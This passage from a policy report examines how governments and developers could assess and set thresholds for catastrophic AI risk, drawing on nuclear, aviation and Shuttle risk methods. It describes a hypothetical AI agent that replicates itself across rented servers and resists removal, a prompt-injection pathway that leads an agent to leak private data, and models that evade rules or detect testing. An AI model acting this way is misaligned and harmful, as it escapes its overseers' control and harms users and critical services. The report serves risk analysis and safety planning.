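The government's own actions have since cast doubt on its labelling of AI as a chronic risk, because it defines a sudden event that needs an emergency response as acute. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) named loss of control as a danger to hospitals and utilities. The government is considering protections through its cyber security bill and has begun work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. These incidents could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments are organised to handle.

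The government treats climate change as a chronic risk and has separate acute entries for the floods and heatwaves that climate change worsens. It could do the same with AI, keeping it as a chronic risk and adding an acute entry for loss of control.

### An American assessment without a ranking

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess threats that could set back civilisation worldwide over the next 30 years, a much longer period than the British register's. RAND carried out the assessment, and Henry Willis and colleagues published it in October 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covers asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI.

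Asteroids are the easiest of these risks to assess. Astronomers have found more than 95% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide and can calculate their orbits decades ahead. In 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, so it may be possible to prevent an impact.

The geological record of supervolcanoes is harder to interpret. In 2018 Jonathan Rougier and colleagues estimated that the largest eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years, with a plausible range of roughly 5,000 to 48,000 years. Nobody can stop such an eruption, but governments can plan for the failed harvests that would follow.

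AI has no comparable record, and experts disagree about how a catastrophe would come about. AI capabilities change from month to month, and AI could also make a pandemic or nuclear war more likely. A single estimate of how often an AI catastrophe would occur would depend on decisions that companies and governments have not yet made.

Willis and colleagues concentrated on how each catastrophe could happen, how the risk was changing, how good the evidence was and what might reduce the danger. They did not build their assessment around probabilities, because a ranking would have put a figure calculated from asteroid orbits next to one that was little more than opinion. Their approach suits such uncertain hazards, but it doesn't tell an official which one to fund first.

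The assessment marks response planning for AI as "not applicable". That makes sense for human extinction, which would leave nobody to respond, but less so for a smaller event, such as an AI agent copying itself onto rented servers, where companies and governments could still act. The British work announced in October assumes that such a response is possible and worth preparing.

The Act also called for a strategy to protect civilians in a catastrophe and an exercise to test it, but there is little public sign of either. Separately, in December 2024 Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, such as energy and water. Most identified threats, vulnerabilities and levels of impact, but all but one left out likelihood. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that AI became a major theme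 of the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, particularly its use in combat and economic competition. The assessment is useful for following rivals, but it does not replace a plan for handling an accident at home.

### A register entry for loss of control

Filling in an entry in the British risk register shows which parts of the method fail for AI. In one invented scenario, an AI agent that manages servers for a large cloud company copies itself onto rented machines in several countries. Each time engineers remove it, another copy restores its access. For three weeks, card payments keep failing and a third of British hospitals cannot open patient records.

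| Box | Entry | Can officials complete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | DSIT | Yes |
| Scenario | The cloud agent described above | Yes, but they need others as well |
| Type and period | Accident, five years | Only by stretching the definition |
| Likelihood | Anywhere from 1 to 4 | No |
| Deaths | 300, score 4 | Yes, once they have a scenario |
| Economic cost | £21 billion, score 5 | Yes, once they have a scenario |
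| Confidence | Low | Yes |
| Response | Paper records, backup payments, emergency contacts at cloud companies | Partly |

The impact boxes are easier to fill in than they look because they require little knowledge of AI, though officials would need to know a great deal about banks and hospitals. The cost is based on losses of £1 billion a day for 21 days, and the deaths result from delayed treatment. Officials could replace these illustrative figures with evidence from the global IT outage of July 2024 and from past cyber attacks on hospitals.

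The register separates attacks from accidents according to whether someone intends harm. Nobody does here, so this risk would count as an accident. But officials estimate the likelihood of accidents largely from data and models, and this agent counters the engineers' moves much as a burglar would. The method for attacks would fit better if officials kept capability and vulnerability but replaced intent with how often a model disobeys instructions in tests. The result would still not be a probability, because nobody knows how well a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in a real company.

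*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the nearest published figure for likelihood. The experts it surveyed estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, if current trends continue. For some areas, including dangerous capabilities, their estimates stayed above 10% even with practical safeguards. A department could give this a likelihood score of 4, the same as for a pandemic.

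It would be a mistake to score the cloud scenario from the experts' estimates, because they judged broad areas of risk, while the register scores the chance of one scenario in one country. They also counted any loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much. Someone who doubts that an agent could keep itself running outside its company's servers might put the chance of the cloud scenario below 0.2%, which scores 1. A score of 4 starts at 5%, which is 25 times higher. The register could show this uncertainty as a line on the matrix, but the line would cross most of it.

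The response box can be partly filled in. Hospitals can practise working on paper, and the government can agree in advance whom to call at each cloud company, but nobody has shown how to find and remove every copy of an AI system spread across several countries. In a more extreme scenario, where the system permanently disempowers or kills everyone, the response box would be empty. The entry would then need a box for preventive measures, which the matrix doesn't have.

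### Where AI belongs

There is a good case for putting loss of control on the matrix anyway, because officials and local planners use it to compare risks and can easily overlook one that isn't there. The register already scores a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, which has no past frequency either. Publishing a score would at least let outsiders challenge it.

A department that has to choose one score from a range of 1 to 4 will be tempted to choose the one that suits its budget, and Hilton's interviewees already suspected departments of exaggerating or playing down their risks. Once the score is on the chart, it looks as reliable as the figure for flooding, even though it is a guess.

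The Lords committee instead emphasises resilience, which means preparing for consequences whatever their cause. A hospital needs paper records whether its computers fail because of an AI agent, a criminal gang or a faulty software update. Such preparation is cheap, and the government should do it regardless. But backups don't stop a system from copying itself, and they don't help if the harm is irreversible. Leaving loss of control to DSIT's register lets specialists work on it without inventing a probability, but it also keeps the scenario away from the people who would run the emergency response.

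The best option is to list loss of control beside the matrix, as an acute risk with a full entry but no likelihood score. The 2025 register already describes a conventional attack on the British mainland without plotting it, and it removed the matrix from its entry on malicious drones. Those gaps may be due more to secrecy than to uncertainty, but they show that the register can include a risk without scoring it. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) is a more detailed companion to the register. A similar companion for AI could set out several scenarios, perhaps starting from the government's own AI scenarios for 2030, and officials could revise it whenever tests showed a large jump in ability.

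A separate list is easy to ignore, as the limited follow-up to the American assessment suggests, so the entry should carry the same duties as any other. Ministers would still have to decide how much to spend without a probability estimate. They could start with measures that help in many scenarios, which is the idea behind robust decision-making. They could also start with cheap measures that would be impossible to arrange once an incident had begun, such as the legal power to order a cloud company to shut down a server.

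## Estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe

Officials could fill in most of a risk register entry for loss of control, but not its likelihood. Nuclear engineers had the same problem in the 1950s, when there had been too few reactor accidents to calculate a rate. They eventually developed probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood of an accident by combining the probabilities of the smaller failures that could lead to it. The method has worked well for finding weak points in reactors and spacecraft, but less well for predicting how often they will fail. Several groups of researchers are now adapting it to AI.

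### From a power cut to a meltdown

An assessment starts with an initiating event, the first thing to go wrong. Suppose a nuclear power station loses its connection to the electricity grid once every ten years. Each time, the reactor shuts down, but its fuel keeps producing heat, and the cooling pumps need electricity.

An event tree follows the accident forward and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. This station has two diesel generators, and either can run the pumps. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's steam can cool the fuel until engineers restore power.

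A fault tree works backwards from a single failure to its causes. Here the failure is "no diesel power". An AND gate joins the two generators, because both have to fail. Each generator has an OR gate below it, because either of two faults is enough to stop it. A generator fails to start two times in 100, and its fuel supply fails one time in 100. For the OR gate, the analyst adds these two probabilities and subtracts the chance of both faults happening together, which gives each generator a 2.98% chance of failing. For the AND gate, the analyst multiplies the two generators' chances of failing, so both fail about nine times in 10,000.

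If the steam pump fails one time in 20, the tree has three endings:

| After the grid fails | Chance in a year |
|---|---|
| At least one generator works | Just under 1 in 10 |
| Both generators fail, but the steam pump works | About 1 in 12,000 |
| Both generators and the steam pump fail, and the fuel melts | About 1 in 220,000 |

The analyst has to estimate each probability given what has already gone wrong. The steam pump may be very reliable on an ordinary day, but the analyst needs its failure rate when the lights are out and the instruments have stopped working.

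The figures come from operating records and tests where these exist. Operators start their diesel generators often enough to count the failures. For a flood that comes once in a thousand years, analysts have to rely on geology and expert judgement.

Since most inputs are uncertain, analysts give each one a range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a value from each range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of results shows how wrong a single estimate could be. Reporting only the average can hide that spread. If nine analysts put a risk at one in a million and a tenth puts it at one in 1,000, the average is about one in 10,000, which is 100 times the estimate nine of them gave.

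*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of nuclear assessment. Level 1, where the example stopped, estimates how often the reactor core will be damaged. Level 2 estimates how often the containment building will then fail and release radioactivity. If it fails in one of every ten cases of core damage, the station has a release about once in 2.2 million years. Level 3 estimates the harm to people and land, which depends on factors such as the wind and how quickly nearby residents leave.

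### When safeguards share a weakness

Like the railway's barriers and detector, the two generators can share a weakness. If they are in the same basement, one flood can stop both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can matter more than everything else in the tree.

Suppose an AI company has three safeguards against people who want help making a weapon. It trains the model to refuse, and it uses a second model to screen requests and a third to screen answers. Each safeguard misses one dangerous attempt in 100. If their failures are independent, one dangerous attempt in a million gets past all three.

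Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause, such as a way of disguising requests that gets past all three. The chance of a shared failure is 5% of one in 100, or five in 10,000. Separate failures that happen to coincide add less than one in a million. The true risk is therefore about 500 times the figure the company calculated.

A fourth safeguard of the same kind would barely help, because the disguise would get past it too. Cutting the shared portion from 5% to 1% would lower the risk about fivefold, so the company should spend its money on making the safeguards different from one another, perhaps by building one on an unrelated model. But the 5% is a guess. Nuclear engineers can estimate the equivalent figure for pumps from decades of breakdowns, while AI safeguards have no comparable record.

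Shared causes of failure are easy to miss because they may have nothing to do with the safeguards' purpose. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled several emergency cooling systems at once. The operators kept the fuel covered with water by other means.

### The record for reactors

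The method took about 20 years to develop. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes an early attempt by General Electric, which ran the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford. In 1953 the company's head of statistics proposed breaking a disaster into a chain of small malfunctions and combining their probabilities. Within eight months the company realised it could not get realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining all the ways a reactor could fail, and its statisticians and engineers didn't understand each other's fields well. Fault trees came later from the Minuteman missile programme. NASA adopted them in the 1960s but then backed away because the uncertainties were so large.

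In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a full assessment of reactor accident risk under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The result, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. It put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. It estimated that someone living near a reactor had a one in 5 billion chance of dying in a reactor accident in any given year, and that other accidents, such as fires and dam failures, were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people.

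That last comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident; the study estimated later cancers separately. The estimates were also nearly impossible to check, because American reactors of this type had run for a combined 200 years without a core melt, far too short a record to test a rate of one in 20,000.

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the study's method but could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. The group found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty and that the executive summary described the full report poorly. The NRC then withdrew any endorsement of the summary and accepted that the original peer review had been inadequate.

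In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the study with identifying weaknesses that led to the accident, although the study had not analysed that plant. The NRC now describes the study as rescued by a major accident.

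Human error remained hard to estimate. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has criticised nuclear plants' risk assessments for assuming that workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows.

By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for a total of roughly 14,500 reactor-years. At an estimated rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of melts was 0.7. There had been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which destroyed five cores. If the estimate had been right, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%.

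The study put a margin of a factor of five either way on its accident probabilities, which would allow up to one melt in 4,000 reactor-years. The record of 14,500 reactor-years is just inside that limit if one counts the three accidents, but outside it if one counts the five melted cores. The comparison is rough, because the study covered American water-cooled reactors and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. Three of the five cores also melted from a single cause, when a tsunami cut off nearly all the emergency power at Fukushima. The analysts knew about such shared failures, which the NRC had covered in a separate appendix in 1975, but it was harder to know how high a wave to plan for at one stretch of coast.

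### The Space Shuttle

NASA's early estimates for the Space Shuttle were much less accurate. Before Challenger broke up in 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one.

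NASA then returned to probabilistic risk assessment, and a 1995 study put the risk at about one in 145 per flight. Columbia was lost in 2003. By the time the Shuttle retired in 2011, two of its 135 flights had ended in disaster, or about one in 68. A NASA reassessment that year concluded that the risk had been about one in ten on the early flights and one in 90 on the last ones. Two losses are too few to establish the true rate, but the observed rate was about twice the 1995 estimate and more than 1,000 times the managers' estimate.

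The method was often most useful for deciding what to fix. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck studied the Shuttle's heat shield tiles and found that 15% of them accounted for about 85% of the risk, and that some of the most critical ones were not in the hottest places. NASA could use this ranking to decide which tiles to inspect first even if the estimate of the total risk was wrong, because an error that affects every tile equally doesn't change their order.

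### Hazard pathways for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns the method into a workbook for AI developers and regulators. Assessors begin with a system's features, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and what it can connect to. They trace pathways forwards from these features to possible harms, as in an event tree, and backwards from harms to features, as in a fault tree.

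In one pathway, an attacker plants a document among the files that an AI agent consults. The agent retrieves it, follows an instruction hidden inside and sends private data to an outsider. Assessors estimate the likelihood of each step separately and record their evidence and assumptions.

The workbook also covers harm from a system that works well. A reactor is dangerous when something breaks, but an AI system might cause a disaster by competently planning a cyber attack. A fault tree that lists only breakdowns would omit this kind of harm.

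Assessors choose from nine likelihood bands, which run from more than one in ten down to less than one in a trillion, and six severity bands. Using bands instead of exact probabilities avoids false precision and lets a team cover many pathways quickly. When assessors still disagree after discussion, the workbook uses the highest well-justified estimate. This is a sensible precaution against overlooking a danger, but it makes the result a cautious figure rather than a best guess. The result is therefore not directly comparable with a nuclear estimate, which is meant to be realistic.

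To estimate a pathway's likelihood, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest multiplying the probabilities of its steps, as in this simplified formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if misused)

They don't put numbers in it. Suppose an assessor thinks the first probability is between 0.5 and 0.9, the second between 0.01 and 0.1, and the third between 0.001 and 0.1. Multiplying the three gives a range from five in a million to nine in 1,000, a 1,800-fold difference.

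The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so a simulation gives a narrower range. If the inputs are independent and every order of magnitude within a range is equally likely, the middle 90% of results still spans a factor of about 130. But the inputs may well be linked. A more capable model could attract more misuse and make each misuse more harmful, which would widen the range again.

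The third input contributes most of the uncertainty. Knowing the first input exactly would reduce the spread only from 1,800-fold to 1,000-fold, while narrowing the third to between 0.01 and 0.03 would reduce it to 54-fold. Many AI evaluations address the first input by testing whether a model has a dangerous capability. In this example, the assessor would learn more by studying what happens after someone misuses the model.

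The formula also needs changing for loss of control, which may involve no misuse. The middle term would have to be the chance that the system acts against its instructions, and the last term would be the chance that nobody stops it in time.

### Asking experts about cyber attacks

Where there are no records, analysts can use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking experts for probabilities. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this on one step of a cyber attack. In the scenario, a criminal gang has already tricked its way into a large company's network, and the experts estimated the chance that it would succeed in creating and installing malware. Forecasters in a separate study had put this chance at 25% if the gang had no help from AI.

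Murray and colleagues then took five puzzles from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises for testing AI models. The fastest human team took seven minutes to solve the easiest and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the gang's AI model could reliably solve. They had 15 minutes per puzzle to write down an estimate, discuss it in a small group and revise it.

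They concluded that the models of the time raised the gang's chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Eleven experts agreed to take part, but only seven finished, and the researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misread the question.

The experts worked in two groups. One thought that many gangs have limited skills and would gain a lot from a model that could solve hard puzzles. The other thought real attacks are messier than puzzles and few criminals know how to use a model well. For the fourth puzzle, the first group's final estimates were between 55% and 60%, and the second group's were 33%. One member of the first group moved from 40% to 55% after the discussion, so part of the gap may reflect who was in which group.

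Models have since gone well beyond these puzzles and taken over the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. The experts still disagree about what such tests mean for real attacks, and harder puzzles would not resolve that disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a realistic task with a model's help.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to nine complete attacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each attack, the team multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage done. Nine experts worked through one of the attacks, ransomware against a small business, which required about 50 estimates from each expert. To save time, the team had a language model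 play five invented experts and supply the estimates for the other attacks.

With the AI models of late 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The language model's probability estimates were close to theirs, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. In the ransomware scenario, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the language model's.

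In two scenarios, AI appeared to make attacks less harmful. This was partly due to a flaw in the method, because the language model gave narrower ranges than the historical figures and left out some of the extreme losses that had raised the earlier average. This result supports Murray and colleagues' advice against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Cyber crime is one of the easier cases because researchers can estimate the risk without AI from the long history of ransomware. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes Luca Righetti's work on biological weapons. One question was how much more likely a deliberate epidemic would become if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza. Researchers could measure the students' success in a laboratory, but they have very few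 past attacks from which to estimate how many would attempt an attack.

### Tests that a system passes or fails

Touzet and colleagues looked at five mature industries and concluded that each combines probabilistic analysis with deterministic analysis, which checks whether a system meets a fixed requirement however unlikely the danger is.

| Industry | Probabilistic part | Deterministic part |
|---|---|---|
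| Nuclear power | The likelihood of thousands of accident sequences | The plant must withstand a set list of "design-basis" accidents |
| Aviation | Likelihood and severity ratings for hazards | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off |
| Finance | The chance of losing more than a set amount | A bank must survive a specified crash or recession |
| Cybersecurity | Expected losses in money | Severity scores for known flaws |
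| US Navy submarines | Limited use for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries | Builders must supply verified evidence that the hull stays watertight |

The pattern is clear in four of the industries. Cybersecurity fits the pattern less well, because severity scores rank flaws but do not indicate whether the system is safe enough to use.

Touzet and colleagues argue that some AI harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove this. The examples from other industries don't meet that standard. An aircraft that can climb after losing one engine can still crash if it loses both. The climb test rules out one cause of a crash, but engineers still have to estimate the likelihood of the others.

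Touzet and colleagues also explain why such proof is not possible for current AI. Nobody can list every possible accident for a system with so many uses, models sometimes find ways around their rules, and nobody can directly test for a catastrophic loss of control. They therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety can be proved mathematically. In the meantime, regulators could set pass-or-fail tests for the equipment and staff around a model. For example, a company might have to show that it can shut down every copy of an agent on its own servers within ten minutes.

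### Whether a rough estimate is worth having

Advanced AI has no record of catastrophic failures on which to base an estimate. Nuclear reactors had hardly any in 1975 either, but engineers had records for pumps and valves and diagrams of how they were connected. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a neural network cannot be divided up in this way, so the likelihood of failures inside the model is the hardest to estimate. Companies can still measure many of the steps outside the model that could lead to a catastrophe, such as how often staff approve a dangerous action without reading it.

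Adaptive opponents make the likelihood of a catastrophe harder to estimate. Suppose a filter stops 99% of phishing emails and an attacker sends 100. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. Touzet and colleagues note that a real attacker uses the first 100 failures to improve the next attempt, so this calculation underestimates the risk. A capable AI system could also search for gaps in its own safeguards. Assessors should therefore state how much skill and effort they assume the opponent has, and redo the estimate when better tools become available.

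Developers often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does, as engineers usually can with a mechanical fault such as a sticking valve. A low failure rate in tests may not hold in new situations, particularly if the model can detect that it is being tested. More tests of the same kind will not remove this doubt, so the estimate needs a wider range than the test results alone would imply.

The list of pathways will also be incomplete, as critics of the 1975 study said of its accident scenarios. The total is therefore at best a minimum, and an assessor should not present it as the whole risk.

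These are good reasons to distrust a precise total, but a company still has to decide whether to release its model. Suppose it declines to spend £10 million on a safeguard against a disaster that would cost society £100 billion. If it gives full weight to harm to other people, it is acting as though the safeguard would reduce the chance of disaster by less than one in 10,000. Writing that figure down gives critics something to check. Murray, Quarks and colleagues similarly defend publishing their uncertain numbers, because experts can then see exactly where they disagree.

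An explicit figure can also mislead. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to convince the public that reactors were safe, and the summary of the 1975 study emphasized reassuring comparisons. Outsiders could find the faults because the full report set out its methods and data. They could not do the same for an AI model if its developer published only a final probability.

Rough models are most reliable for comparing options, because uncertain inputs often cancel out. In Wisakanto and colleagues' formula, a safeguard that halves the chance of misuse also halves the total risk, whatever the chance that misuse leads to harm. This holds only if the safeguard doesn't change the chance that misuse leads to harm. It might raise that chance, since the people who get past the safeguard are likely to be the most skilled, but the assessor can see which assumption to check. A regulator can't use the same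 model to determine whether the remaining risk is five in a million or nine in 1,000, so the model is a poor basis for enforcing a numerical limit.

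## Setting the level of risk a society accepts

Before a regulator can enforce a limit on risk, someone has to decide what the limit should be, a question engineers phrase as "how safe is safe enough?" Governments have answered it for reactors, chemical plants and aircraft with risk thresholds, which are levels of likelihood and severity of harm above which someone must act. These thresholds rest on judgements about what people will put up with, even though they look like engineering results, and governments did not design them for a technology that might kill everyone.

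### Everyday risks as a yardstick

Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, made a well-known early attempt to determine how much risk a society accepts in a 1969 article in *Science*. Starr reasoned that people show which risks they accept by how they live, so past death rates indicate what they will tolerate from something new. Starr used the death rate from conventional electricity, about four deaths a year for each large power station, as a benchmark for nuclear power. Starr also estimated that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them.

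The alternative is to ask people in surveys, as *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) notes in its comments on Starr's method. Death rates show what people put up with, perhaps because they did not know about the danger or had no choice. Surveys can pick up concerns that death rates miss, such as dread or unfairness, but the answers depend on how the questions are worded.

Starr (1981) later proposed specific figures in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*. The upper limit was one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, about the same as the ordinary risks of daily life. Designers would aim for a much lower figure, so that a plant would probably stay within the limit even if the risk estimate was badly wrong.

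A footnote in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) gives the lower figure as 10⁻⁸ deaths per person per year, or 0.1 deaths per million people, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 deaths per million. The same mistake appears in the abstract of Starr's own paper and in the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Starr almost certainly meant 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million. *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Solomon and Nelson, 1982) lists only that figure. It also fits Starr's description of the target as a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards, if that risk is about one in a million a year.

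### One person or a whole town

Starr's figures limit individual risk, the chance that a particular person will die in a given year. Societal risk is the chance of an accident that kills many people at once. Suppose a factory has a one-in-a-million chance each year of an explosion that kills everyone within a mile. Each neighbour faces the same individual risk whether ten or 10,000 people live there, but the societal risk is much higher with 10,000.

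A limit on individual risk is a poor safeguard against global catastrophe. If human extinction had a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, the risk to each person would be just within Starr's upper limit, even though the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year and the event would kill everyone at once. A society that wants to rule out such a risk needs a limit on societal risk as well.

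Experts disagree about whether a large accident should count for more than many small ones that kill the same number of people in total. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel that advises the NRC, proposed raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 1,000 people would then count as about 4,000 deaths. Solomon and Nelson objected that this counts some harms twice if the analyst has already included indirect effects, such as evacuation.

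### How the United States set its reactor goals

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 called for "adequate protection" of the public but did not define it, so for two decades regulators relied on engineering judgement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the regulators' advisory committee called for numerical goals, and it proposed a trial set in 1980. Pollution from a coal plant killed an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. Partly on that basis, the committee proposed a limit of ten cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear power and a goal of fewer than two.

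The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with industry, public interest groups and academics. It published a draft for comment in 1982, tested a revised version for two years from 1983, and adopted the final policy in August 1986. Under the policy, nuclear plants should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and their risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity.

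Two numerical objectives support these goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For an average person living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, for example, the limit on prompt deaths is one in 2 million each year. Neither objective limits how many people a single accident may kill.

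The best-known American figure, one core melt per 10,000 years of reactor operation, is less official than people often assume. It appeared in drafts of the policy, but the commissioners left it out of the final version. In 1990 they called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" and told staff not to impose it as a requirement.

The 1986 policy also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define "large". Staff worked on a definition until 1993, when they concluded that any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the health objectives it was meant to support. They abandoned the effort and instead used the core-damage benchmark and a one-in-ten limit on the chance that the containment fails after core damage.

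Solomon and Nelson reviewed about 90 criteria proposed over ten years and found that very different numbers could have equally plausible justifications. The proposed limits on core melts ranged from one in 2 million to about one in 220 per reactor per year, and reactors already running would have failed some of the stricter ones. The NRC had to choose a number, and its main claim to legitimacy was that it had consulted widely and published its reasoning.

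The NRC left sabotage out of the 1983 version because it had no basis for measuring the risk. A similar policy for AI would leave out deliberate misuse, one of the main dangers.

### Britain's bands and the price of safety

Britain's figures resulted from a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended in 1987 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. The HSE did so in 1988, revised them in 1992 after public comment, and set out a version for all industries in 2001.

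A yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. An operator whose risk falls between these limits must make it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means paying for every further reduction unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test comes from a 1949 court judgment about a miner's death. Ziosi and colleagues report the same two limits for nuclear plants today.

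Suppose a chemical plant has a one-in-20,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 people, and a new valve would halve that chance for 40 years. The valve would save an average of 0.05 lives, worth £100,000 at £2 million a life. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a valve that cost £250,000. Under ALARP the operator would probably have to buy it, because a cost of two and a half times the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. The HSE has set no fixed multiple, so inspectors have to judge each case.

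In a 1983 trial policy, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) valued each person-rem of radiation exposure avoided at $1,000. A person-rem is a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, had proposed $100. To require safety improvements at an existing plant beyond adequate protection, the NRC must show that they would increase safety substantially and that the benefit justifies the cost. The advisory committee worried that cost-benefit calculations would come to dominate safety decisions.

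ALARP would be very demanding if applied to the risk of extinction. A measure that cut the yearly chance of extinction by one in a billion would save an average of eight lives a year, worth £16 million at £2 million a life. An AI developer would have to spend at least that much on it. But it is hard to prove that any measure has this effect. British operators can often satisfy inspectors by following established good practice, but AI developers have little to follow.

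### One in a billion

In 1988 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised that any failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The figure was based on accident records, which showed about one serious airliner accident per million flight-hours, with about a tenth of these caused by faults in aircraft systems. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which gives one in a billion hours for each.

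The limit therefore applies to one type of failure in one aircraft, and the total risk across a fleet can be many times higher. If all 100 types of failure were at their limit, a fleet that flew 10 million hours a year would average one catastrophic accident a year.

A government would need to divide a limit for AI in the same way. Suppose it accepted a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a catastrophe from all frontier models together. With ten developers running five models each, an equal share would be one in 50 million per model. If the government allowed every model the full one in a million, the total risk would be 50 times the intended limit.

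### Stretching a British limit to eight billion deaths

The HSE also has a criterion for societal risk. At a single major industrial site, an accident that kills 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. The HSE based this limit on the risk that society had been willing to tolerate from the oil and gas sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames estuary.

Fifty deaths once in 5,000 years comes to an average of 0.01 deaths a year. One way to extend the criterion is to hold that average constant, so that an accident ten times as deadly may happen only a tenth as often:

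maximum yearly frequency = 0.01 ÷ number of deaths

For eight billion deaths, this gives about one in 800 billion a year. With the American committee's exponent of 1.2, the result would be about one in 35 trillion.

The HSE intended the criterion for one site with a known population nearby, and did not publish a line for extending it to larger disasters. The residents of Canvey Island could complain, sue or move away, and the rest of the country would have survived the worst accident there. Extinction would leave no survivors and no future generations, so counting deaths does not capture all of the loss. Nobody could check whether a risk was below one in 800 billion a year, because the universe is only about 14 billion years old.

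Published estimates of the risk from AI are far above the extended limit. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Spread evenly over 78 years, these come to about one in 20,000 and one in 2,600 a year, or about 40 million and 300 million times the limit.

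The gap is so large that the exact slope of the line hardly matters. Even if the superforecasters had overestimated the risk a millionfold, the actual risk would still be about 40 times the limit. Accepting a risk as large as they estimated would mean accepting far more risk from AI than Britain would accept from a chemical plant by the same measure.

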